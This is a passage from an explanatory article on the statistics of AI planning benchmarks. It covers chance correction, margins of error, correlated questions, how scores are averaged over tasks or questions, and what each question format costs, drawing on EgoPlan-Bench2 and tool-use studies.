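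The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that always ruled out two of the four options and guessed between the other two would score 50%. Its corrected score would be one third, even though it never knew any answer for certain. The corrected score is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, but it isn't a literal count of the answers a model knows.

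Whole-plan questions also have a chance level, though it is usually very low. If a test listed the five actions for making tea and asked for an order, 3 of the 120 possible orders would work, so a random order would be correct 2.5% of the time. When the model has to come up with the actions itself, the chance level is close to zero.

### Sampling error

EgoPlan-Bench2 has 1,321 questions, so GPT-4V's score on it has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. Correcting for guessing widens this margin, so the corrected score of 10% could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%.

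Scores for parts of the test are much less certain. GPT-4V answered 27.72% of the 404 questions about work correctly, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, so it may have done no better than guessing. The 24 scenarios average 55 questions each, so the margin of error for a single scenario is about 12 points.

The results don't show an effect of video length in either direction, although Qiu and colleagues write that performance declines as videos get longer. GPT-4V scored 33.62% on videos of up to 30 seconds and 31.54% on longer ones, a difference of less than one standard error. Of the 21 models, 14 scored higher on the longer videos, but most of them were close to chance on both lengths.

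These margins assume that the questions are independent, which they aren't if several come from the same task. A model that misunderstands a task is likely to get several of its questions wrong. If a test takes m questions from each task, and r is the correlation between a model's results on two questions from the same task, the effective number of questions is the actual number divided by:

1 + (m − 1)r

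Suppose a test has 1,300 questions, 13 from each of 100 tasks, and r is 0.2. The divisor is 3.4, so the test is only as precise as one with about 380 independent questions. A margin of 2.5 points becomes 4.7.

EgoPlan-Bench2 largely avoids this problem because its questions come from 1,113 videos, with an average of 1.2 questions per video. The matched experiment avoids it completely because it draws one next-action question and one whole-plan question from each of the 300 tasks.

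### Long tasks and the unit of averaging

A recording of N actions can yield N next-action questions but only one whole-plan question. EgoPlan-Bench2's tasks have 4 to 20 actions, so the longest could supply five times as many next-action questions as the shortest.

For example, a test might have 50 tasks of 4 actions and 50 of 20 actions, and a model might choose the right action 90% of the time in the short tasks and 60% in the long ones. Its score averaged over all 1,200 questions is 65%, because 1,000 of them come from the long tasks. Its score averaged over tasks is 75%. Both figures are correct, but only the average over tasks gives each task the same weight as a whole-plan test would.

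The mix of task lengths can determine which format produces the higher score. In the tool-use study by Ma and colleagues, models working step by step built on their own earlier calls. Of the 882 tasks, 653 needed three tools and only 70 needed one. GPT-4 scored 10.3 points higher on three-tool tasks when it wrote the whole plan at once, but 5.7 points higher on one-tool tasks when it worked step by step. On a test with only these two lengths, GPT-4 would score higher overall working step by step if one-tool tasks made up more than about 64% of the total.

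Whole-plan scores also depend on whether the unit is the delivery task or the plan. In *DualWorldBench*, Claude Opus 5 completed 94.5% of the delivery tasks when it had both text and images, but only 51.3% of its plans met the strict standard for success. A plan can complete many deliveries and still fail because of an invalid action, an overloaded vehicle or a delivery scheduled before its pickup. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 100% on both measures, so it led Claude Opus 5 by 5.5 points on delivery tasks and 48.7 points on plans.

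Averaging scores across benchmarks can hide planning performance almost entirely. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) reports an average of 70.02% over 18 benchmarks, five of which test planning. The others test skills such as reading text in images and judging distances. If the model scored 10 points higher on each of the five planning benchmarks, the average would rise by only 2.8 points. The paper separately reports long-horizon planning on simulated tasks averaging 10.73 steps, and that result is better evidence of how well the model generates whole plans.

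### What each format costs per task

Testing every action in an N-action task takes N calls to the model, while generating a whole plan takes one. When the history consists of images, the amount of computation also depends on how the test samples the video.

| Format | Calls | Images | Images if N = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan from one image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One next action from 8 images | 1 | 8 | 8 |
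| Every next action, 8 images each | N | 8N | 96 |
| Every next action, one image per observation so far | N | N(N + 1)/2 | 78 |

Sampling eight images per question keeps the input to each call about the same size but can miss short actions. Showing every observation avoids this, but the total number of images grows with the square of the task's length. A 20-action task would need 210 images across all its questions, compared with 160 under fixed sampling.

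The 842 next-action questions from Luo and colleagues need about 9,200 frames in total, roughly four times as many as their 1,973 whole-plan questions.

More frames don't guarantee a better score. The models that Qiu and colleagues tested received between 6 and 100 frames per question. Video-ChatGPT scored 23.8% with 100 frames, while GPT-4V scored 32.6% with eight.

Unlike the steps of an execution test, next-action questions with a recorded history don't depend on the model's previous answers, so researchers can run all N at once.

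The comparison would also be fairer if both formats used the same number of model calls. With the 12 calls needed for 12 next-action answers, a model could instead draft a whole plan and revise it up to 11 times. In the experiment with six open models, a single round of self-criticism, guided by a list of error types, raised whole-plan scores by about 22 points. An unknown part of the 33.9-point gap may therefore be due to the one-shot plan using only one call.

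### What a report should state

Readers need seven facts to judge whether two planning scores are comparable. The table lists these facts for EgoPlan-Bench2 and for the two halves of the matched experiment.

| Fact | EgoPlan-Bench2 | Matched next actions | Matched whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1 action | 1 action | Every action |
| Source of the history | Video of a person | Recorded tool calls and results | No history |
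| Answer format | One of four letters | A tool call with exact inputs | A chain of tool calls with described inputs |
| Accepted alternatives | None | Any action the judge finds valid | Any plan the judge finds workable |
| Chance level | 25% | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Task lengths | 4 to 20 actions | Average of 12.5 steps for the full whole-plan set, not these 300 | Same tasks |
| Unit of averaging | Question | Task | Task |

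For the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lengthened, Sun, Wang and colleagues also had it simulate the tool calls and results in the recorded history. On those tasks, it was therefore the only model continuing a history in its own style. This probably gave it only a small advantage, if any, because in experiments with phone agents, models gained at most a few points from reading their own earlier outputs.

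Reported task lengths are hard to interpret without a definition of a step. The benchmark's summary lists 85 whole-plan cases with more than 20 steps, but the percentages in its results by length fit a group of only 52. The two breakdowns probably count steps differently. For example, one may count the steps in the original record and the other the tool calls in the reference plan.
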